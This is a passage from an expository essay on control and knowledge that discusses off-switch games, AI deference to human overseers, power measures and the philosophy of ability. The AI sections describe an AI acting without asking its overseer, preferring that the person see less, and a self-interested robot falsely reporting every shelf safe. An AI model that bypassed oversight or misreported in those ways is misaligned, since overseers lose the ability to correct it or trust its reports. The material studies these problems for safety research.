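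In Sierra Miranda and Studer's simplified version, a has a fixed strategy. If b has a 1, a gives the hint to c, and if not, a tells b that she has none. Whether the finesse is safe depends on who knows that a uses this strategy.

| What the players know about a's strategy | After the hint to c, does b know that she has a 1? | Does a know in advance that b will know? |
|---|---|---|
| b does not know it | No | No |
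| b knows it, but a does not know that she does | Yes | No |
| b knows it, and a knows that she does | Yes | Yes |

In the second row the finesse would work, but player a would be taking a risk. The cards are the same in all three cases, so only a's knowledge about what b knows can make the hint safe for a.

Sierra Miranda and Studer also consider two agents, a and b, who start with the values 0 and 1, tell each other their values, and have to agree on one of them. Agent a picks either the smaller or the larger value and doesn't announce which. They prove that a's choice becomes common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is common knowledge. This supports the claim that coordinating without talking requires common knowledge of a strategy, but only if agreeing requires the chosen value to be common knowledge. If b only has to end up with the same value as a, it is enough for b to know a's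 strategy.

### A person with an off switch

The same questions arise for a person who can switch off an AI. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game*, in which an AI can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. Both want the outcome that the person prefers, but only she knows which that is. If the action might be good or bad for her, the AI does best by letting her decide. This assumes that she knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. Their game has four steps:

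1. Chance picks a state of the world, and the person and the AI each observe something about it.
2. The AI disables its off switch and acts, or switches itself off, or waits for the person.
3. If the AI waits, the person lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends only on the state and on whether the AI acted.

Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest expected payoff.

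Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

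| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0 the person expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The table compares this with three other arrangements. Each sum lists the payoffs in the order legacy on 1.0, legacy on 2.0, modern on 1.0, modern on 2.0.

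| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never waits | (3 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 | 1/2 |
| The AI always waits | (0 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 | 1 |
| The AI runs legacy code at once and waits if the code is modern | (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 | 7/4 |
| Both know the version and the type of code | (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 | 2 |

Garber and colleagues give the figures 1 and 7/4 and report that the policies producing 7/4 are the only optimal pair. The figures 1/2 and 2 are not in their paper but follow from the payoffs.

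When the code is legacy, the AI does better by not asking, because a person with version 1.0 would give the wrong answer. She can't rule out that the code is modern and would crash her computer, so she would refuse and miss the payoff of 3 from running legacy code. If she has version 2.0, she would agree anyway and lose 1, so asking doesn't help then either. Asking does help when the code is modern, because her refusal prevents the crash.

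If the AI always waits, the person alone decides whether the code runs. She can prevent a crash by refusing. But on version 1.0 she doesn't know whether agreeing would delete her files or crash the computer, so if the code is legacy code, she has only uninformed influence over the deletion. Under the best pair of policies she loses even this influence over legacy code, although the AI wants exactly what she wants and she makes no mistakes. One truthful message from the AI, "legacy" or "modern", would raise the payoff to 2 with the person making every decision.

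This is an instance of a general result. If one side's observation contains everything that the other's reveals about the state, the better-informed side can make all the decisions without any loss, even if it doesn't know the full state. The AI can therefore always wait if the person is better informed, and never needs to wait if it is better informed itself. The same holds if one side can send the other everything it has observed, since the recipient then knows at least as much as the sender.

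### Why better information can mean less deference

In between these extremes, one might expect the AI to defer more as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less, using a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

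First suppose the person sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. If it begins with 1, running the code loses on average whichever type it is, so she refuses, and if it begins with 2, she agrees. The AI then does best by always waiting, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she sees the full version number but cannot see whether the code is A or B. She can agree on 1.1 and refuse on 1.0, which is right for B but wrong for A, because A earns 1 on version 1.0 and loses 2 on version 1.1. Her extra knowledge makes her a better judge of B but a worse judge of A. The AI therefore asks her only about B and runs A without asking, and the expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

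Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. In another example, an AI that fixes bugs can see whether a program has few, some or many bugs, but not whether the programmer is a novice or an expert. A novice always gains from its help, but an expert loses 4 if there are few bugs, loses 1 if there are some, and gains 2 if there are many. The AI asks unless there are many bugs. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks in neither case, because even an expert gains from its help on average across the two cases.

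In all these games, giving either side more information never lowers the best expected payoff. It lets the pair separate cases they previously had to treat alike, and the best way to do so may involve more or less waiting than before.

The effect of limited communication is just as hard to predict. In one of Garber and colleagues' games with 20 equally likely states, running the code by mistake carries a penalty of 30. If the person can't send any message, the AI defers to her after one of its five possible observations and otherwise switches itself off, and the pair scores 1. If she can send a single bit beforehand, the pair avoids every mistake and scores 1.3, and the AI also defers in some further cases. The AI therefore defers less without the bit, even though it knows less.

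However, waiting less isn't always more dangerous. The AI that receives a bit waits more often than the one that receives no message, but it also sometimes acts without permission, which the other never does. Measuring safety by how often an AI waits would therefore make the AI that receives a bit look safer.

Garber and colleagues also state that giving the AI an extra message to send can make it wait less. Their example doesn't show this, because with two messages available, an AI that always waits can earn 39/4, the same as the policy they call best. Slightly raising one payoff in their table breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the claim is still correct.

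If the person knows that the AI asks only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern, much as a's hint to c reveals b's card in Hanabi. In the File Deletion Game, she would give the same answers without this inference. Garber and colleagues find that when people don't draw such inferences, extra information can lower the payoff. A person who sees that her situation is risky on average may refuse even though the AI would have asked only when it was safe, which gives the AI a reason to prefer that she see less.

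Garber and colleagues argue that this may still be a concern even though the best pair of policies by definition gives the person the highest payoff, because a payoff function may not express everything she wants. For example, she may care about being asked. They leave open how often cases like their examples occur in practice.

### Mistakes, costs and repeated rounds

The off-switch results assume that the person is rational, that asking has no downside, that the game is played once and that both sides have the same goal. Relaxing the first three assumptions changes the numerical results more than it changes the basic problem.

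*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the original off-switch game with two probabilities, one that the person prefers the AI's proposed action and one that she decides rationally. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad and an irrational person always chooses wrongly. The AI should then let her decide only if she is more likely to be rational than it is to be right on its own. An AI that is 95 per cent sure what she wants would overrule her if she is right 90 per cent of the time. This argument for deference becomes weaker as AIs get better at predicting people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also allows for limited rationality, and criticises an earlier version of the game for giving the AI no way to learn the person's preferences from her actions.

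The File Deletion Game can easily include a penalty for each question the AI asks. When the code is modern, waiting earns 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, so 2.5 on average, while deciding alone has an expected payoff of 0. The AI should therefore stop asking if the penalty is more than 2.5. For a person who is interrupted hundreds of times a day, it may well be that high. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses this problem of when to use a person's limited capacity for oversight, not how to find out what she wants.

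*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines a penalty for asking questions with private information on both sides. In one example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will fall, but the operator can't see this. She sees a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, with an average loss of 840, and a 70 per cent chance that the grasp is safe and earns 430. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that asking wouldn't change her decision, so it goes ahead without asking and drops the load, although stopping would have been better for both.

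The failure disappears if the robot asks only when it sees a hazard and the operator knows this. She can then infer from a question that the bracket is broken, and she stops the robot. Although the robot is only 50 per cent sure that she has the preferences described above, this rule is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking. The sensors, the switch and the cost of a question are the same in both cases, so the off switch was useless only because the operator didn't know what a question meant.

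Tong finds that the operator can also learn this if the two play many rounds. She may learn from the results of earlier grasps, but then some loads have to fall first. She may also learn from the robot's questions, which influence her decisions from the next round on.

### Advice that nobody can check

In all of these examples except *The Oversight Game*, the adviser and the person being advised want the same thing. Tong's solution depends on this agreement. A robot that cared only about finishing its picks would never ask about a broken bracket, because asking might get it stopped. If the operator required it to report on every shelf, it would call them all safe.

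Suppose she doesn't know which kind of robot she has. It is honest with probability h, and otherwise it always reports that the shelf is safe. She can believe every warning, because only an honest robot gives one. A report of "safe" is worth less. If h is one half, 15 of every 100 grasps are hazardous but reported as safe, and 70 really are safe, so the chance of a hazard after such a report is 15/85, or about 18 per cent. That is lower than 30 per cent, so she still goes ahead. If reports cost nothing, her expected payoff is

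0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × (1 − h) × 840 = 49 + 252h.

She can expect 301 with a robot that is certainly honest and 49 with one that certainly isn't, which is the same as she can expect without advice. The value of the advice is therefore proportional to the probability that the robot is honest. She can't raise that probability by asking the robot, since an honest robot and a dishonest one would both say yes. She needs other evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor or a look at the shelf.

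Neither Tong's model nor *The Oversight Game* covers an AI that knows more than the person and wants something else. The two players in Tong's model share a goal. As Tong notes, the players in *The Oversight Game* may have different goals, but that game has no private information about preferences or about the quality of the AI's proposals.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, but changes the AI's goals instead of asking when an AI with the person's goals would defer. It shows that a small set of utilities, or measures of what the AI should achieve, is enough to guarantee that the AI is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. It then extends the result to several steps. The off switch counts as working in a given state if waiting for the person and being told to switch off would leave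 the AI off. This guarantee secures the person's influence even when she knows less than the AI, provided that developers can give an AI these goals. But she also needs to know when to use the switch. In the File Deletion Game, her expected payoff is 1 if the AI always waits but reports nothing, and rises to 2 only if the AI also tells her truthfully which code it has.

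## Whether control requires knowledge, and how partial knowledge is measured

The two-sided test requires an agent to recognise one strategy that secures an outcome and another that prevents it. Some philosophers think this is too strict a condition for control. Two sentences about the robber, in the case where the code is 0, help illustrate the disagreement.

- The safe would open if he typed 0.
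- The safe would open if he tried to open it.

Suppose a safe would open if a robber typed 0 and stay shut if he typed 1. These two facts make up his counterfactual influence over the safe, and they are true whatever he knows. Whether the safe would open if he tried to open it depends on what he would type, which depends on what he believes. A robber who knows the code would type 0. One who doesn't would pick a key at random, so we can say only that the safe would open with probability 1/2, or 1 in 100,000 if the code had five decimal digits.

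The second sentence therefore implicitly involves knowledge, though strictly it requires only a belief that happens to be right. Suppose the code is 0, and the robber is convinced of this because 0 is his lucky number. He would succeed whether he tried to open the safe or to get himself arrested, even though he doesn't know the code.

### Power and the word "can"

Theories of social power often start by asking what would happen if a person wanted a given outcome. In *Toward a Theory of Social Power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed power over an issue by asking whether a person would get whatever outcome he wanted. A want leads to action only through beliefs about what to do, so a clerk who knows the code to a safe has power over it, and an ordinary robber who doesn't know the code does not. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), separated abilities that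 include knowing what to do from abilities that don't, and argued that the right notion depends on why one is asking. For example, a bank deciding which burglars to worry about needs the notion that includes knowledge, while an engineer checking whether the keypad works needs only the one that doesn't.

Philosophers of language have found the same two notions in the word "can". A theory that goes back to David Hume holds that someone can do a thing if she would do it if she tried. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, gives a counterexample. Susie enters a lift in which the wires for the second and third floors are crossed. If she tried to go to the second floor, she would end up on the third. But it sounds odd to say that she can't go to the second floor, since pressing the third-floor button would take her there. An amended theory says that she can go there if *some* available action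 would get her there if she tried to do it.

The amended theory gives different answers depending on how we divide up the actions. In another of Mandelkern's examples, Lucie faces 100 buttons. Number 77 disarms a bomb and the others set it off, but she doesn't know which is which. If her actions are "push 1", "push 2" and so on, one of them would certainly disarm the bomb, so she can disarm it. If they are "disarm the bomb" and "don't disarm the bomb", she has only a small chance. In a similar story, a person faces ten buttons, and we can say the chance that they can engage an autopilot is 1 or 0.1. The theory also allows answers in between, such as 0.2 if we divide the buttons into odd and even, but Mandelkern finds no such reading. So speakers appear to use only the two counterfactuals, one about the particular button and one about trying.

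Schwarz (2021), in *Ability, control, and chance*, distinguishes an "effective" and a "transparent" reading of claims about ability. Someone who has never learned the digits of pi has the effective ability to recite the first ten, because he can say "three", "one", "four" and so on. He lacks the transparent ability because he doesn't know what to say. Schwarz accepts that, on the effective reading, he can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, since all he has to do is move the pieces in a certain way. He argues that only transparent ability requires control, and that this control consists in knowledge. If you know what you would have to do, it is up to you whether you do it.

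*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) argues against those who think that every kind of ability requires control. Its example is a wild dart thrower who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Many people feel that a lucky hit would not show that she was able to hit it. But if we ask for the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye at three o'clock, the natural answer is one in a thousand, while the chance that she will hit it in a controlled way is zero. If ability required control, the first chance could not be higher than the second.

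Mandelkern uses "control" in a strong sense and grants that the thrower controls whether she tries. The argument is persuasive about the word "able". It also implies that "she was able to stop it" is weak evidence that she controlled whether it stopped, because the sentence may be true of someone who could have stopped it only by luck.

### Whether intentional action requires knowledge

The debate about intentional action directly concerns the stronger notion. In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese start from the common view that people control what they do intentionally. They propose that someone controls what she is doing if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it.

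Their examples support both parts. A clown who tumbles for an audience exercises his knowledge of how to tumble. A clumsy person may realise in mid-fall that he is tumbling, but he isn't exercising any such knowledge. In another case, which they take from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, Fred can prevent a nuclear reactor from exploding only by entering a ten-digit code that he doesn't know. Like the robber, he has to guess, here from ten billion possible codes. He types the first ten digits that come to mind, and they are right. Fred shuts the reactor down, but he doesn't seem to have entered the correct code intentionally.

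A third case is meant to show that a justified true belief is not enough for control. The goddess Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché model. Her arrow passes through it and hits a real deer behind it. She had good reason to believe she was shooting a deer, and she was, but only by accident. Beddor and Pavese conclude that she did not control whether she shot a deer, because she did not know that she was shooting one.

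Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, reply with cases of skill that often fails. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat (a batting average of .359, compared with .263 for the average player). When Pujols tries for a hit and gets one, Shepherd and Carter say, he does so intentionally and through an exquisite exercise of control. But he fails 64 per cent of the time, so he can't know during the swing that he is getting a hit. On their view, control reduces luck but need not eliminate it. They argue that an action can be intentional even if it could easily have failed, whereas a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

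Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, had already offered an answer to such cases. The agent needs to know only that what she is doing is sufficiently likely to succeed, not that she will succeed, and how likely is sufficient may vary with the task. Pujols surely knows that his swing is sufficiently likely to succeed.

The robber case is a problem for both sides. With two possible codes, he opens the safe half the time, so he has a higher success rate than Pujols, and he knows what it is. If a 36 per cent chance is enough for a hit, it is hard to see why a 50 per cent chance isn't enough for opening a safe. Yet opening the safe by guessing seems no more intentional than Fred's success. So the difference between the robber and Pujols can't be their success rates or whether they know them.

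A better explanation is that Pujols adjusts his swing to the flight of the ball, while the robber's choice of key does not depend on the code. Anyone who guesses between two keys succeeds half the time, but Pujols gets more hits than other professionals and far more than someone who swings without looking. Shepherd and Carter cite his advantage over other professionals when they credit his results to control. On this account, control requires that the agent's action vary with the facts that determine which action works. An agent that knows those facts can meet this condition, but perhaps an agent that responds to them without knowing them can too.

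Two further cases support the weaker requirement. In one, from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, trainee pilots wake up either in a real cockpit or in a perfect simulator. Simone is in a real plane and shoots accurately at real targets. She can't rule out that she is in the simulator, so it is doubtful that she knows she is hitting anything, but she seems to control her shots. The two-sided test is at least as strict here as Beddor and Pavese's theory. One of the states Simone considers possible contains no targets, so no strategy hits a target in all of them.

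In the other case, a skilled batter faces a pitcher who throws underarm. He has no idea whether his usual method will work, but he tries it and hits the ball. Critics of the knowledge requirement say that he had control without knowing that his method was a way to hit the ball. In the logicians' terms, he had objective ability without subjective ability, as did the robber before he guessed. The logics don't distinguish between them, although the batter watches the ball and the robber has nothing to watch.

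Luck in *acquiring* a method is harder to judge. Pavese discusses Bob, who learns to fly from an impostor. The impostor means to give him bad advice but, through incompetence, gives him correct advice. Yuri Cath, who uses the case against the knowledge requirement, thinks that Bob flies intentionally and with control. Pavese thinks that Bob's success is too lucky, because his beliefs about how to fly could easily have been false. But once Bob has the right method, he will land planes as reliably as a properly trained pilot. The robber with the lucky number is worse off, because he would go on typing 0 if the banker changed the code. Bob seems to control his plane and to lack only a good reason to trust his method.

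Even Beddor and Pavese don't require people to know that they are acting *intentionally*. Juan Piñeros Glasscock had argued against that requirement with a story in which Sisyphus mops floors from noon to midnight with water that slowly gets dirtier. At noon he is intentionally cleaning the floors, but by midnight he is only making them worse. Suppose that people who act intentionally always know it, and that knowledge needs a margin for error, so that what Sisyphus knows at one moment is still true a moment later. Then at noon he knows he is intentionally cleaning, so he is still doing so a moment later. The same reasoning applies at each later moment until midnight, which contradicts the story. Beddor and Pavese avoid the contradiction by requiring only that he know he is cleaning.

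The same argument gives a reason to doubt the logical law that an agent that knows how to do something also knows that it knows how. The law holds if states fall into separate groups, with the states in each group looking alike. But if each state only resembles its neighbours, as the water at one moment resembles the water at the next, an agent can know how to do something without knowing that it knows how.

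### Control without a rule one can state

Psychologists have studied people who respond to the right facts without being able to say what they are doing. These psychologists sometimes use "control" for a property of the task. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* defines a task as having control if it requires actions that people can learn, even if a participant hasn't learned them yet. Someone who has learned them has competence. The robber's single guess involves no control, because there is nothing to learn, but using an unfamiliar machine may involve control even before the user has learned to operate it.

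The best-known experiments of this kind come from Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent's *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). Participants managed a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they chose one of twelve workforce sizes, from 100 to 1,200, and the computer then reported the output, between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. They had 30 trials to reach and hold a target of 9,000 tons. Nobody told them the rule, which was

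new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a random −1, 0 or +1,

with the workforce in hundreds and output in thousands of tons.

The obvious approach of hiring 900 workers and keeping them does not hold output at the target of 9,000 tons. If the last output was 6,000 tons, output goes to 12,000, back to 6,000 and up to 12,000 again, apart from the random part. The right workforce, in hundreds, is halfway between the last output and the target, in thousands of tons, so it has to change from trial to trial. Because of the random part, Berry and Broadbent counted any output within 1,000 tons of the target as a success. Even a participant who knew the rule would sometimes miss. After an output that was an odd number of thousands, she could aim at exactly 9,000 tons and always succeed, but after an even number she could aim only at 8,000 or 10,000 and would miss a third of the time. The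 two cases are equally common in the long run, so the best possible success rate is 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, practice made people better at running a simulated factory but no better at answering written questions about how it would respond. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to explain their choices aloud. People who controlled the factory better tended to answer the questions slightly worse. Berry and Broadbent concluded that people can learn to control a system without acquiring knowledge they can put into words.

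Later researchers doubted that control and reportable knowledge were so separate. In 1989 William Stanley and colleagues asked practised participants to explain the task to newcomers. The explanations helped the newcomers, so the practised participants could put some of their knowledge into words. However, their control had improved well before their explanations became useful. Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry found in 1995 that good controllers stay close to the target and so see fewer situations, which may be why they do worse on questions about other situations. In the same year, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found that participants did best in situations they had already met, which suggests that they had memorised which workforce had worked after which output rather than learned the rule.

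Such a memory is very close to a natural strategy, which is a list of conditions and actions. It is also uniform, since it depends only on an output the participant can see. It is less clear whether she has know-how in the logicians' sense. Being unable to state the rule doesn't count against her, because knowledge in these logics is defined by what an agent can distinguish, not by what it can say. But in these logics an agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows. If she knows that 800 workers will bring the output from 6,000 tons close to the target, she should be able to answer a question about that case. When she chooses correctly but answers incorrectly, no single list of the states she considers possible fits both her choices and her answers.

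She seems to have a limited kind of control. She can bring the output close to 9,000 tons from familiar situations, more reliably than before but not every time. If she were asked to hold it at 3,000 tons, she might have to start learning again. The two-sided test requires the ability to hold the output at a different target, and training on a single target gives little evidence of that ability.

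### What a bit of information can buy

If control depends on responding to the facts, it comes in degrees, because an action may depend on them strongly or weakly. Information theory measures this dependence. The *entropy* of an uncertain outcome is the average amount of information, in bits, that one gains by learning it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome already known has an entropy of 0. The *mutual information* between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average.

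In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on what observation can add to control. Let X be the initial state of a system and C the controller's action. The limit is

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X; C),

where ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy and I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and action. The term for control without observation is the best the controller could do blind. So each bit observed can buy at most one additional bit of control.

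The unlabelled switch meets this limit exactly. If both wirings are equally likely, the wiring has an entropy of 1 bit. When the visitor moves the switch without knowing the wiring, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is still 1 bit. If she sees a label that tells her the wiring, her action carries 1 bit about it, and the lamp is certain to be on, so its entropy falls by 1 bit. If she instead follows a neighbour's advice that is right nine times out of ten, the lamp's entropy falls to 0.47 bits. This is a reduction of 0.53 bits, the same amount of information that the advice carries about the wiring.

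For blind Ann's timer, which gives light at every push, an observation buys nothing, because she can already make the light certain without one.

However, entropy is a poor measure of control over a safe. With 100,000 possible codes, the code itself contains 16.6 bits. But a robber who types a code at random will almost certainly fail to open the safe, so the entropy of the result is only about 0.0002 bits. If he learns the code, he can open the safe every time, and the entropy falls to 0. The entropy barely changes, even though he has gone from almost certain failure to certain success. Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds, but it concerns how predictable the outcome is, not whether the agent can choose it.

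### Empowerment and the safe with N codes

*Empowerment* comes closer to measuring choice. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to later states of the world. An agent that can bring about any of k states with certainty has an empowerment of log₂ k bits. To calculate it, one finds the probabilities of choosing each available action that make the resulting state most informative about the action taken.

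The following figures for the safe follow from the definitions and are not from the literature. Suppose there are N equally likely codes, and the robber may type one code or walk away. The only two results are "open" and "shut", and jail counts as "shut".

If we take the actual code as fixed, one entry opens the safe and every other entry leaves it shut. The robber can then bring about either result, so his empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This calculation doesn't depend on what he knows, so it measures counterfactual influence.

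If we instead average over the codes he considers possible, every entry opens the safe with probability q = 1/N. All the entries are now equivalent, which leaves him with two actions, typing something and walking away. Suppose he types with probability x. The safe opens with probability xq, and the information his action carries is

H(xq) − x H(q),

where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Choosing the best x gives

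empowerment = log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1−q)/q)).

For N = 2, this is log₂(1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32 bits, reached by typing 40 per cent of the time. For N = 10, it is log₂(1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁹) = log₂ 1.0387, or about 0.055 bits. A robber who knows the code can again choose either result with certainty, and so has 1 bit.

In the original game the robber can't walk away. With the codes averaged out, all his actions have the same effect, so his empowerment is 0 bits for every N. The 0.32 bits he has with two codes when he can walk away therefore come entirely from having that action, whose result he knows.

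### Counting the goals a person can attain

Empowerment doesn't refer to anything a person might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does, as part of an objective for AI systems that would preserve people's power. A goal, for them, is a set of states in which a person would have what she wants. They calculate her power in two steps:

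1. For each possible goal g, find her capability C(g), the probability that she would attain g if she had that goal, reduced by a discount for every step it takes.
2. Raise each capability to a power ζ, add the results, and take the logarithm: I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The second counterfactual is built into the first step, since C(g) depends on what she would do if she wanted g.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. For example, goals a person cannot attain should make no difference, and her power over two unrelated matters should add up. They also want reliable options to count for more than unreliable ones, so that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. This requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. They favour ζ = 2, partly for its symmetry. With that value, someone who can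 choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who gets each outcome with probability 1/k whatever she does has −log₂ k bits.

Let the goals be "open" and "shut", with ζ = 2 and no discount. An informed robber can attain either for certain, so his power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. An uninformed one who may walk away can be sure of "shut" but attains "open" only with probability 1/N, so his power is

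log₂(1² + (1/N)²) = log₂(1 + 1/N²).

This is 0.32 bits for two codes and 0.014 for ten. If "shut" describes the present state rather than the final result, the figures are the same for a robber who must type, because the formula gives the maximum score to a goal already attained. The table compares the measures and includes the case where he must type and "shut" describes the final result.

| Measure, in bits | Knows the code | Doesn't know it, N = 2 | Doesn't know it, N = 10 |
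|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, code fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment, codes averaged, may walk away | 1 | 0.32 | 0.055 |
| Goal-based power, may walk away | 1 | 0.32 | 0.014 |
| Empowerment, codes averaged, must type | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal-based power, must type | 1 | −1 | −0.29 |

The two values of 0.32 agree only by coincidence. For large N, empowerment falls roughly in proportion to 1/N and goal-based power in proportion to 1/N², because the exponent penalises unreliable options.

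In the last row, the robber is less likely to open the safe with ten codes than with two, but his score is higher. This is because he attains "shut" with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, and log₂(0.1² + 0.9²) is greater than log₂(0.5² + 0.5²). The measure gives a higher score when one result is very likely, even if the person does nothing to bring it about. It is therefore a better measure of how reliably someone's possible wishes would come true than of how much she contributes to making them come true.

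*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a case that matches the robber with two codes who has to type one. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. If the robot gives her two labelled buttons and she uses them perfectly, she has 1 bit of power. If it simply does A, she has 0 bits. If it gives her two buttons without telling her what they do, she can only choose at random, and her power is −1 bit at ζ = 2.

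So by this measure, uninformed influence is worse than no influence. This result comes from the exponent, since with ζ = 1 the unlabelled buttons and the robot that always does A would both score 0. Whether the result is reasonable depends on what the person needs. Somebody who has to plan ahead may prefer the robot that always does A. But if she can press the buttons repeatedly and watch what happens, the unlabelled pair is clearly better, and a calculation for a single press doesn't include that advantage.

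### How the measure represents the person

C(g) depends only on how the world works and on a model of human behaviour, which gives the probability that a person with a given goal will take each action. Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling behaviour as a mixture of habit and deliberate choice. When a person chooses deliberately, she is more likely to take actions that seem better to her, and a parameter β sets how strongly she favours them. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

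This measure gives different results from empowerment when there are many options. Suppose each of k buttons attains a different goal. A perfectly rational person has log₂ k bits of power, so adding buttons always increases her power. If her rationality is limited, her chance of pressing the right button is e^β/(e^β + k − 1), which falls as k increases. Heitzig and Potham show that her power is greatest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 buttons, at which she presses the right one 53 per cent of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 buttons, she has 1.5 bits.

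The model also includes her beliefs about what other people and the AI will do. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, she expects the AI to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. They make this assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make promises and label its buttons, "not for realism". The measure therefore describes a deliberately cautious person, who may act differently from the real person.

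In the basic formulas, a person's behaviour may depend on the whole state of the world, including facts hidden from that person. If the code is part of that state, the formulas allow a model in which the robber types the correct code without knowing it. ATEL had the same flaw. For such cases, the 2025 paper gives a second version in which behaviour depends only on what the person has observed and remembers.

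The result can therefore be no better than the model of the person. If an AI's model wrongly assumes that the robber knows the code, his calculated power with ten codes rises from 0.014 bits to 1 bit, although he still doesn't know it. An AI that tries to increase people's power would then have no reason to tell him the code. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate model makes people look more powerful than they are, and they call for independent attempts to find such failures.

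Even with an accurate model, the measure counts only whether people attain their goals, not whether they know how to. The robber with the lucky number therefore scores 1 bit, the same as the clerk. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI with their objective might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. They suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts.

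## Responsibility for outcomes the agent did not know how to prevent

Measures of power start from a choice and consider its possible results, whereas judging responsibility means starting from a result, usually a bad one, and working out who could have prevented it. Philosophers often begin with the *principle of alternative possibilities*, according to which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt named the principle in 1969 to argue against it, but logicians have found it useful because "could have done otherwise" can mean "had a strategy".

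Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, count a group as blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group had a strategy to prevent it. Their example is a grandfather whom Californian police arrested in 2018 after a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin. The grandfather did nothing that made the girl's death certain, but on their account he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. They connect this kind of blame with legal liability for negligence.

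*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) extends the idea to decisions with several steps. An agent has *counterfactual responsibility* for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

Despite its name, this kind of responsibility requires more than counterfactual influence. To launch Minuteman II missiles, the US President had to give the order, and two officers then had to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch. But suppose the country is under attack and the President gives no order to strike back. If both officers would have obeyed, the President had counterfactual influence over the launch but still couldn't have guaranteed it. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the failure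 to launch.

The principle states only a necessary condition for responsibility, but the definition treats it as sufficient. We should therefore expect the definition to make too many people responsible, and it does, most clearly when information is hidden.

### Drawing straws

In 2017, two candidates for a seat on Northumberland County Council in England tied and drew straws to decide the winner. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a long and a short straw so that only the ends show. Bob pulls one and wins the seat if it is long.

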